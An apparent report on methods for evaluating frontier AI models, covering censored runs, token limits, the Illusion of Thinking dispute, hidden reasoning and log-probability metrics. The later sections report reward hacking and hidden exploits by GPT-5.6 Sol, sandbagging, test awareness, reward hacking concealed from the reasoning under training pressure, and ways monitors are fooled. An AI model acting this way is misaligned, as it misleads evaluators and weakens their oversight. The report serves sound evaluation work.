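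An interruption can go unnoticed when an agent delegates work to subagents. Anthropic warns that one turn can produce several refusals, and that the fallback setting does not carry over to model calls made inside a tool. A subagent may therefore return nothing while the main agent carries on and submits a poor answer, and the run will look complete unless the log also covers the subagents.

### Treating interrupted runs as censored

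When a classifier stops a run at step 20, the tester knows that the model had not solved the task by then, but not whether it would have done so later. Statisticians call such observations *censored*, and *survival analysis* offers methods for using them. The same problem occurs in medical trials when a patient moves away before the end. The researchers know that the patient was alive at the last visit, but not how long the patient lived after that.

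Take an invented set of 100 runs on tasks of one type. Thirty succeed within 20 steps. At step 20, a classifier stops 40 of the 70 runs still going. The other 30 continue to the end, where 9 succeed and 21 fail. The blocks-as-failures score is 39%, and the answered-only score is 39 out of 60, or 65%. The 65% is too high if the blocked runs were like the ones that continued, because the quick successes finished before the classifier acted and make up half of the completed runs. Survival analysis corrects for this. Seventy percent of runs were still unsolved after step 20, and 30% of those that continued succeeded, so the estimate is

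30% + 70% × 30% = 51%

The same calculation works step by step:

estimated success rate = Σ R(k) × s(k) / n(k)

R(k + 1) = R(k) × [1 − (s(k) + w(k)) / n(k)]

This formula is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. Here n(k) is the number of runs that reach step *k*, s(k) is the number that succeed at that step, and w(k) is the number that end there with a wrong answer. R(k) is the estimated share of runs that would still be going at step *k* if there were no blocks, and it starts at 1. A run that ends with a wrong answer is not censored, because it can no longer succeed.

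The method assumes that, among runs that reach the same step, the blocked ones would have done as well as the others. Output classifiers can easily break this assumption. The estimate is too low if they mostly stop promising runs, and too high if struggling agents trip the filter more often because they try more commands. Mixing tasks of different difficulty can also bias the estimate, so testers should calculate it separately for each type of task and each agent program. The method fails completely when no run gets past a certain point, as on LatchBio's long tasks, because there is then no data on the later steps.

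A tester can use partial logs to check the assumption. In the example, the tester could count how many runs had found the flaw by step 20. If 30 of the 40 blocked runs had found it but only 10 of the 30 others had, the blocked runs were clearly ahead, and the tester should report the bounds of 39% and 79% instead of the 51%.

A token limit that applies equally to every run does not pick out promising runs in this way. It does hide everything beyond the limit, so the reported result should include the limit, for example "solved within 64,000 tokens".

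### Partial credit, checkpoints, resuming and discarding

*Partial credit* awards points for the stages that the model completed before its response was cut off. It works best when a program can check each stage, such as finding a flaw, crashing the target and taking control of it. The tester should define the stages before seeing any results. An interrupted run's score is a minimum, so averaging it with the scores of finished runs understates what the model can do.

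With *checkpoints*, the tester saves the files and conversation after each step, or prepares a correct starting point for each stage. The model can then attempt the last stage even if a classifier always stops it during the second. If it passes three stages 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, its estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of the three, 36%. This estimate assumes that success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. It may also be too high, since a prepared starting point is usually tidier than what the model would have left for itself.

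*Resuming* works better after a token limit than after a block. Anthropic's sample code sends the visible text back and asks the model to continue. The request does not include the reasoning behind that text, so the model may take a different approach. If the limit cut off a tool call partway through, Anthropic advises resending the request with a higher limit. After a block, the tester has to remove or reword the turn that triggered it, so the resumed run is a second attempt at a slightly different task and its result should be reported in a separate column.

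Discarding interrupted runs is simple and does little harm when a network fault caused the interruptions. It is the worst choice for long tasks in sensitive subjects, where it may leave only the easiest runs. For a claim about capability, it is usually best to combine partial credit for what the model did, a checkpoint test of the later stages, and bounds for the whole task.

### When reasoning uses up the allowance

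Hidden reasoning counts towards the token limit, and according to OpenAI it can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If the reasoning uses all the allowed tokens, the reply is marked incomplete and contains no text, but the customer still pays for the reasoning.

OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer, then adjusting that number to suit the prompts. A test of hard problems may need far more. Anthropic's Python library requires streaming for limits above about 21,000 tokens, which also preserves the partial text.

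Comparisons between effort settings are especially easy to get wrong. Suppose a model at low effort finishes all 200 test questions and gets 120 right. At high effort it would get 150 right, but it runs out of tokens on 50 questions, including 30 that it would have solved. It therefore also scores 120 at high effort, and the tester concludes that extra reasoning does not help.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) is a good example of careful practice. The researchers asked models to answer with a probability and gave Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and their own local reasoning models the same 24,000-token budget. They explained that a response cut off before the final answer has no readable probability. They recorded refusals and interface errors separately from unreadable answers.

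### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In 2025, researchers argued over whether a well-known set of failures came from the models or from limits on the length of their answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made larger without changing the rules. They took 25 samples at each size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models up to 64,000 tokens.

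The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. The model had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The researchers suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

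#### The objection about output length

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, argued that the test treated a failure to write out a long answer as a failure to reason. At about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and the list for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well before that, at fewer than nine disks, where the list needs only a few thousand tokens. He argued that the models stopped early because they predicted that the answer would be too long. In someone else's rerun, a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

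Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did this very accurately in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the algorithm. Writing the program is a different skill from carrying out 32,767 moves without an error, and textbook solutions to this puzzle are easy to find.

His other objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, so the models had failed at an impossible task. Readers commenting on *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critique of the Apple paper on the forum LessWrong, debated whether the researchers had used a boat for three, because the appendix was unclear.

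The argument about impossible puzzles is correct, even though The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant his reply as a joke and that it was full of errors. Marcus used this report to defend Apple's work in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

#### Apple's reply

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks and the River Crossing results for six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. The models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 moves with ten disks.

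A token limit cannot cause an illegal move 40 lines into a list, so such an error is strong evidence against the claim that the answers ran out of space. It is weaker evidence against the claim that models gave up, because the researchers analysed only samples in the requested format, which may have excluded some answers that a model had shortened.

#### Later reruns

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. On River Crossing, when they used only solvable puzzles, the model handled up to 100 pairs. It struggled most with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where few solutions exist, so difficulty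 did not simply increase with the length of the solution.

Giving up was common in some models. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) reran the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks on six models, keeping every puzzle within the token limits. A panel of AI models then read the reasoning and sorted the failures into those where the model abandoned the task as too long and those where it tried and made a mistake.

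| Model | Share of failures where the model gave up over length |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The two highest figures are for models that Apple had tested, which supports Lawsen's guess. The figure for o4 Mini may be too low, since OpenAI does not return that model's full reasoning.

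A model that gives up might have failed even if it had continued. Igbinedion and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions that did not mention worries about length. On puzzles with seven disks, the detected rate of such worries fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. Giving up was therefore not the main obstacle, at least for this model.

The remaining failures need not mean that reasoning suddenly collapses. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small internal errors build up over a long task until one of them changes the output. Their formula can be written as

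accuracy = P(χ² < q / (r × c²))

where *c* is the length of the task, *r* a small noise rate, and χ² the sum of *q* squared random numbers from a standard bell curve. The value of *q* reflects how many wrong outputs compete with the right one. The formula fitted most of their results well across eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, and about 200,000 prompts, though it failed in one case. A simpler formula with an independent chance of error at each token fitted poorly.

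If q = 2, r = 0.0001 and *c* is the number of moves, the predicted accuracy is almost 100% for five disks, 92% for six, 46% for seven, 14% for eight and 4% for nine. The drop looks like a collapse on a graph with disks along the bottom only because each extra disk doubles the length of the task.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. It attributes the sharp decline on the Tower of Hanoi to errors that compound as the task gets longer and to a limit on how well models track the puzzle's state.

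The token limit therefore explains little of Apple's result below 13 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 probably failed many of the larger puzzles because they gave up, and the early illegal moves are real mistakes. The original accuracy curves could not separate these causes, and they are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Checks that expose truncation

Several inexpensive checks would have settled much of this dispute sooner:

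- **Plot failures against output length, with the limit marked.** Failures often rise with length simply because hard problems take longer. A cluster of failures right at the limit points to truncation.
- **Rerun the cut-off items with twice the limit.** The tester should also rerun some items that the model finished but got wrong, at both limits, because some failures will turn into passes by luck.
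- **Find the first mistake.** If it comes well before the cut, a longer allowance might not have saved the answer, although a model that checks its work could still have corrected it.
- **Calculate the length of the shortest correct answer.** It has to fit within the limit with room left for reasoning.
- **Solve every item with an ordinary program first.** This would have caught the impossible River Crossing puzzles.
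- **Search for signs of giving up.** Phrases such as "the pattern continues" are easy to find in visible text, but a model may also give up in hidden reasoning and simply return a short answer.
- **Report the share of cut-off answers next to every score.** The share should appear separately for each model, effort setting and task length, with blocks and token limits in different columns.

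## Judging a model whose reasoning is hidden

Igbinedion and colleagues could read DeepSeek R1's reasoning, so they could work out how often it gave up on the Tower of Hanoi. Their figure for o4 Mini was less certain because OpenAI does not return that model's full reasoning. Most testers of frontier models have this problem with every result, since they can see the model's answer but have to infer why it gave it.

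### Five uses of full reasoning

When a model reports no flaw in a program that has one, it may have missed the flaw, or it may have found it and not reported it. The model's reasoning would often show which. Without it, the tester can still recognize an open refusal, but can't tell an unstated one from a lack of skill by looking at the answer. The tester can also set a harmless task that needs the same skill, such as finding an ordinary bug of similar difficulty. If the model does well on that, unwillingness becomes a more plausible explanation for its first answer.

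Testers who can get a helpful-only version of the model can run a stronger check by comparing the two. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, did this for GPT-5. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports average rates of covert, deceptive actions across 24 test environments of 2.46% for GPT-5 and 28.36% for the helpful-only version. The released model's low rate was therefore not due to an inability to deceive.

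A model may also fail a test on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. Its reasoning might contain a plan to get some answers wrong, for example to avoid looking dangerous. A tester who can't see the reasoning can look for unexpected results, such as a score far below an older model's, or failures on easy items by a model that solves hard ones. Blocked responses and token limits can produce the same results, so the tester has to rule them out first. These checks would miss a model that underperformed slightly and consistently.

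Evaluators also want to know whether the model suspects a test. METR, a research organisation that assesses catastrophic risks from frontier models, writes in *Progress Report December - February 2026* that AI systems are typically aware of being tested and behave better as a result. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by Mowshowitz, quotes an example from Google's model of that name. Argon reasoned that if it tampered with a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", and concluded that it must not do so. A tester who saw only the actions would have recorded good behaviour and missed the reason for it. When the reasoning is hidden, the best available check is to run a more realistic and a less realistic version of the same scenario. A difference in behaviour is informative, but if there is none, the model may have recognised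 both versions as tests.

When a model's reasoning is hidden, cheating is easier to detect in agent tests than in tests that ask only for a final answer, because much of it happens in commands and files that the tester can log. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Undetected cheating makes a score too high, so hidden reasoning can cast doubt on a model's successes as well as its failures.

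The last use of visible reasoning is to see how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. When the reasoning is hidden, testers can instead use saved files, checks on each stage of the task, and repeated attempts. In November 2025, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, a programming project that would take a skilled person more than 20 hours. All five attempts failed, but in one the model got notably further than GPT-5 had. A question with a one-word answer leaves no comparable evidence of partial progress.

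### What the interfaces return

Recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, include an empty reasoning block in their replies by default. The block is still worth logging because its presence shows that the model reasoned. Claude can skip reasoning on requests it treats as simple. Anthropic also warns that if a developer changes the reasoning setting between a tool call and its result, the interface turns reasoning off for that request without reporting an error. A tester who doesn't notice the missing block could wrongly record that the model reasoned.

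Developers can ask for summaries instead. A newer option, still in beta, returns only the short progress notes that some models write between tool calls. In Anthropic's sample, the model writes that a program never renews an expired login token and adds that it is about to edit the file responsible. Such notes could help a grader judge how far an agent got.

The style of the summaries has changed too. Opus 4.6 and earlier models return the first few lines of reasoning in more detail than the rest, while Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, summarises from the first token. A study of how often successive Claude models mention being tested would therefore partly measure changes in how their reasoning is summarised.

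OpenAI also returns summaries only on request, and a customer's organisation may have to verify its identity before receiving them for the latest models. The level of detail varies by model, and the `auto` setting selects the most detailed summary available. In OpenAI's sample reply to a question about the capital of France, the summary mentions wanting to add "just a hint of that charm" to the answer. It is written in the first person and reads like a transcript, so a reader could easily forget that it is a summary.

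Google similarly provides what it calls thought summaries if the developer sets `includeThoughts` to true. *Gemini の思考*, Google's Japanese guide to the feature, tells developers to expect some reasoning blocks with an empty or missing summary, for instance when the reasoning involves images. If a remark is missing from a Gemini summary, the reason may therefore be only that the step was not summarized.

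There is little published evidence on how much these summaries leave out. Anthropic says its summaries keep the key ideas but gives no figure to support this.

An evaluator with access to the raw text could measure the loss. METR has already run a suitable experiment. It gave agents a side task to carry out alongside their main one, and a second model, the *monitor*, tried to spot which agents were doing it. METR also measured how much it helped to give the monitor the agents' reasoning. To test summaries, an evaluator would add a third condition in which the monitor gets the summary. If the monitor catches a share *a* of side tasks from actions alone, *s* with summaries and *r* with raw reasoning, the share of the benefit that summaries preserve is

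(s − a) / (r − a)

Suppose the monitor catches 50% of cases from actions alone, 60% with summaries of the reasoning, and 90% with the raw reasoning. Summaries then add 10 percentage points where raw reasoning adds 40, so they preserve only a quarter of the benefit. This result would apply only to the summariser and the kind of hidden behaviour tested.

### METR's reviews of raw reasoning

Developers have sometimes given METR the full reasoning that ordinary customers can't see. The first large case was GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also detected many cases of cheating.

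METR published more detail about its search for sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It obtained 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from two versions of the model. Thirty came from scenarios meant to elicit blackmail and other harmful acts, 20 from tests of the model's ability to plan subversion, and 31 from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR staff read the first group, and a monitor based on GPT-5 screened the other 51. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. METR found no sign that the model had considered underperforming.

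How much does a clean result like this prove? In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If a share *r* of runs involve sandbagging and the monitor catches a share *d* of those, the chance of catching none in *n* runs is

(1 − d × r)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result. For the 31 research tasks, which matter most for a capability score, *r* is about 12%. If the monitor caught only 30% of real cases, because real sandbagging was subtler than the artificial examples, the limit would rise to about 31%. The review is good evidence against frequent, openly planned sandbagging, but much weaker evidence against occasional or unwritten sandbagging. METR gave more weight to the scores' agreement with the trend from earlier models, OpenAI's expectations and other benchmarks.

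The raw text was also sometimes hard to interpret. In one run, the model used the phrase "code illusions" while choosing a solution, apparently to flag solutions that might not be valid. METR had seen similarly odd language in GPT-5. A human reader or a monitor could miss a plan written in such terms.

METR's search for cheating was much larger and depended less on visible reasoning. Its monitor checked 385 runs, at most 31 of which had visible reasoning. It flagged 27 runs, and staff confirmed 14 of them as cheating. The same monitor had caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models. Much of the cheating in agent tests is therefore detectable from actions, though the 95% figure doesn't cover kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed.

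Even a few cheating runs can have a large effect on METR's main measure, the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *H* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. There are few very long tasks, so changing the result on some of them can move *H* a long way. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the 14 cheating runs as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

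For GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating mattered far more. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a version without some of its safeguards. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent program. It published three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
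| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | |

A tester who missed all the cheating would have reported a time horizon at least 24 times as long as METR's standard figure. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no results for several of the most informative long tasks, which is the missing-data problem described earlier. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models.

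### Assurances from developers

Reviewing a model's reasoning reveals little if the developer has trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. METR therefore asked OpenAI for written assurances as well as transcripts. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also stated that it knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's main results and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

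METR says it did not independently verify these statements. The developer has an interest in a reassuring evaluation and is the only party that can see its own training runs. Its assurances can also be sincere but wrong if it has made a mistake in training that it hasn't noticed. Still, specific written answers are better than none. A whistleblower or a later investigation could contradict a statement about how OpenAI trained the model, whereas a vague claim that the model is honest cannot be shown to be false.

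A tester with no such relationship can look for similar statements in system cards. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, for example, Google writes that it avoids training directly against its reasoning monitors or using their output as a training signal. If a system card doesn't include such a statement, the tester should ask the developer and report whether it answered.

### Evidence an ordinary tester can collect

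Token counts give a rough measure of effort. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens in each reply. In its sample, reasoning accounts for 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens. Claude's billed output includes reasoning tokens, so a tester can estimate their number by subtracting the tokens in the visible answer from the billed total.

Reasoning-token counts are most useful in matched comparisons. Suppose a tester writes 40 pairs of equally difficult tasks, and one version in each pair mentions a test of dangerous capabilities. The model solves 70% of the neutral versions, using a median of 6,000 reasoning tokens, and 30% of the others, using a median of 700. The tester would have good reason to suspect that the model made less effort on the second group. This would not prove sandbagging, because mentioning the test might have led the model to decline part of the work for safety reasons.

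Equal token counts are even weaker evidence, because a model can use thousands of tokens on a dead end or on planning a believable mistake. Comparisons also require the same effort setting, and they are unreliable across providers because different providers' models split text into tokens differently.

Evaluators can use a large token budget to rule out the possibility that a model failed only because it ran out of tokens. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a larger budget would probably not have made many of the failed runs succeed.

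Evaluators can also switch the reasoning off, on models that allow it, and compare the scores. Anthropic permits this for Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, but not for Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. If the score drops sharply without reasoning, the model needs to write out its work to solve the tasks, so the summaries of its reasoning probably contain information about how it solved them. If the score hardly changes, the model can do the work without writing it down, and even the full text of its reasoning might omit important steps.

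A tester can also ask for a short explanation of the answer. This is different from asking Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning, which can trigger the `reasoning_extraction` block described earlier.

A short explanation is new text that the model writes for the reader, and it may be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. It is most useful when it contains facts that the tester can check. If a model's exploit fails but its explanation correctly identifies the faulty line and what is wrong with it, the model understood the flaw, whatever its hidden reasoning contained. Testers should make the same request for every item, because asking for an explanation can change the answer.

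Researchers can test these methods on models with downloadable weights. One researcher can run a model with its reasoning visible, let a colleague judge the same runs from token counts and explanations alone, and see how often the colleague gets the cause of failure wrong. That gives an error rate for the method, but the rate may be different for Claude or GPT. On the Tower of Hanoi, for example, DeepSeek R1 failed mostly by giving up, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely gave up, so one model's reasons for failing are a poor guide to another's.

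### Whether written reasoning shows what drives the answer

Hidden reasoning may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may leave out or misrepresent what produced the answer. If so, a tester who cannot read it loses less information than it seems.

METR's work suggests that how much a model's written reasoning reveals depends on the difficulty of the task. It gave models questions they could not feasibly answer without a clue, and checked whether an automated monitor could detect from the reasoning that the model had used it. When the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect this. Models are more likely to leave simple shortcuts unmentioned. For example, a model can copy "the answer is C" from a file without mentioning it, but if the answer has to be decoded first, the model may need to do the decoding in its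 written reasoning.

The difference arises because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation in which each step depends on the last has to pass through the tokens it writes. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Progress Report March - June 2026* concludes that none of them could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, and that monitoring the reasoning is therefore likely to work for hard tasks.

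An exercise at Anthropic supports this conclusion. A METR researcher, playing a misbehaving model, spent weeks trying to defeat the company's monitoring software and could disable or fool it with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which correspond to a model's reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because someone who expected monitors to read the notes would have written them more carefully.

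Models can hide some of their reasoning too. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Google's findings, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat reasoning monitors when motivated, but it does worse on hard tasks when it does so. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what appears in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

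How much models can do without writing anything is also uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates this for OpenAI's Astra using METR's measure, the time a task takes a human. The central estimate is 7.2 hours, but the interval runs from 13 minutes to no upper limit, because Astra scores at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Adding hypothetical results from harder benchmarks lowers the estimate to figures such as 25 minutes or 1.6 hours. METR's reassurance about hard tasks would still hold at 13 minutes, but with a time horizon of several hours, a model could do a good deal of work that someone reading its reasoning would not see.

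#### Google's October 2026 training case

Training can make reasoning less faithful, according to a case in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). To estimate how training affects a model's reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run in which training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The analysis concerned *reward hacking*, or taking shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task properly.

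According to figures Cheng quotes, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model initially takes 100 shortcuts and mentions about 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, the model would take 126 by the end of training, mentioning about 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. An evaluator who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report a 10% fall, even though the total had risen. An evaluator who searched for suspicious words would report a fall of more than half.

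Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, which is good evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released, so the percentages may not carry over to a full-scale model. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because the model's mentions of shortcuts fell faster than its use of them, which may not have fallen at all.

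*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, had warned that readable reasoning, though promising for safety, might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says the company is preparing for scenarios in which monitoring reasoning no longer works. It would then rely more on *AI control*, which means limiting the damage a model could do if it tried to misbehave.

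Reasoning that shows no signs of misbehaviour is therefore ambiguous evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model showed far fewer such signs, METR might become more concerned, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Apollo Research's argument that full reasoning is not enough

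Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception need more than the raw text, mainly because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The evidence comes partly from Anthropic's own study of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used *probes*, which look for a particular idea in the numbers inside a model while it works, and a tool that turns those numbers into words. It found signs of unwritten test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote that it might be in a test in 0.8%. A later Anthropic method found such signs 16% of the time where the model had written nothing about being tested.

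Apollo Research also argues that reading a model's reasoning is a weaker method than experimenting on it. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The remarks therefore affected the model's behaviour. For GPT-5, Apollo at first treated a correlation between such remarks and honest behaviour as clear evidence of the same effect, but later withdrew that interpretation. Such a correlation could also arise if the scenarios that look most like tests happen to be those where honesty is easy.

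Apollo tests models for deception and would benefit from deeper access, but Anthropic produced the Mythos Preview figures, and the o3 experiment was a joint project with OpenAI. Probes also make mistakes, which is a more serious weakness. Apollo's essay gives no false-alarm rate for either Anthropic method, so neither 6.5% nor 16% is a reliable estimate of how often the models recognised a test.

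METR's confidence in monitoring and Apollo's doubts can be reconciled. A plan to sabotage a company's servers takes many steps, and current models probably have to write most of them down. Recognising a test, like copying a visible answer, may take only one step, so a model can do it without writing anything. Raw reasoning is therefore better evidence of complicated misbehaviour than of whether the model believed it was being watched. A tester who has only summaries should report that the summaries did not mention awareness of being tested, never that the model showed none.

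## Measuring without log-probabilities

A tester who cannot read the model's reasoning still gets its final answer, but a bare answer does not show how close the model came to giving a different one. Take a four-option question whose correct answer is C. When two models are about to write their letter, they have these (invented) probabilities:

| | A | B | C (correct) | D | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
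| Model 1 | 46% | 3% | 44% | 2% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

If each model writes its likeliest token, both answer A and score zero. The log-probabilities of A and C are −0.78 and −0.82 for Model 1, and −0.07 and −4.61 for Model 2. The difference between two log-probabilities, called the *margin*, is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. Model 1's margin is 0.04 nats, so a better prompt or a little more training could easily change its answer to C. Model 2's margin is 4.5 nats, so A is 93 times as likely as C.

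### Measurements that use the probabilities

In *likelihood-based scoring*, the test software does not ask the model to write anything. It reads off the probability of each option and counts the likeliest as the model's answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, set out the steps. The software first discards every token that is not an option and rescales the rest:

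P(C among the options) = P(C) / [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)]

For Model 1 this is 0.44 / 0.95, or 46%. The method also works when a model would refuse to answer or use the wrong format, because the model still assigns a probability to every option.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A common measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts *N* answers into groups by confidence and computes

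ECE = Σ (n(g) / N) × |accuracy(g) − average confidence(g)|

where n(g) is the number of answers in group *g*. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 70 right, and is 60% confident in another 100 and gets 58 right. Its error is half of 20 points plus half of 2 points, or 11 points.

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a text it did not see in training:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

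A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some tests for leaked benchmark items also use perplexity. If a question's published wording has a much lower perplexity than a fresh paraphrase, the model may have memorised the question. These measurements need probabilities for text that the tester supplies. The log-probability options that OpenAI and Google have offered cover only the model's own output, so even testers with access to them cannot calculate perplexity directly.

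### Early signs of an ability

Probabilities can also show progress that pass-or-fail scores don't. If a model's chance of solving each task rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, it will probably score zero on a 100-task test both times, even though the probability it gives to a correct solution may have risen a great deal.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to predict how 18 open reasoning models would rank on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. They gave each model worked solutions written by stronger models and recorded how well it predicted each token. They reasoned that, before a model can produce a full solution by itself, it may already predict the key steps of an expert's solution well if it is shown everything that leads up to them. A combination of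 80 such statistics ranked the models on benchmarks it had not been fitted to with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The models' average loss on ordinary web text, the logarithm of perplexity, reached only 0.36. Evaluators therefore lose more without the probabilities of expert solutions than without general perplexity.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used reference solutions to predict how often larger models would solve mathematics problems. They tried to predict the results of the model trained with the most computing power in Pythia, a family of small open models, from those trained with less. The formula based on the probability of reference solutions had stable parameters even when fitted to models trained with about 100,000 times less computing power than the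 target. Formulas based on computing power or model size needed models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's computing power to reach stable parameters. The final predictions were about equally accurate, however.

Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than the log-probability of the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) measured how closely results on individual questions followed the computing power used in training. On one science benchmark, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to the available options, and fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The correlation weakens because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so a forecast has to predict those too. For example, a model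 might raise the correct answer from 20% to 30% while a tempting wrong answer rises from 15% to 40%, and its score on that question would go from right to wrong.

This research used open models, most of them small. It does not show how much warning the same methods would give for a frontier model, and an outside tester cannot find out without that model's probabilities.

### What providers return

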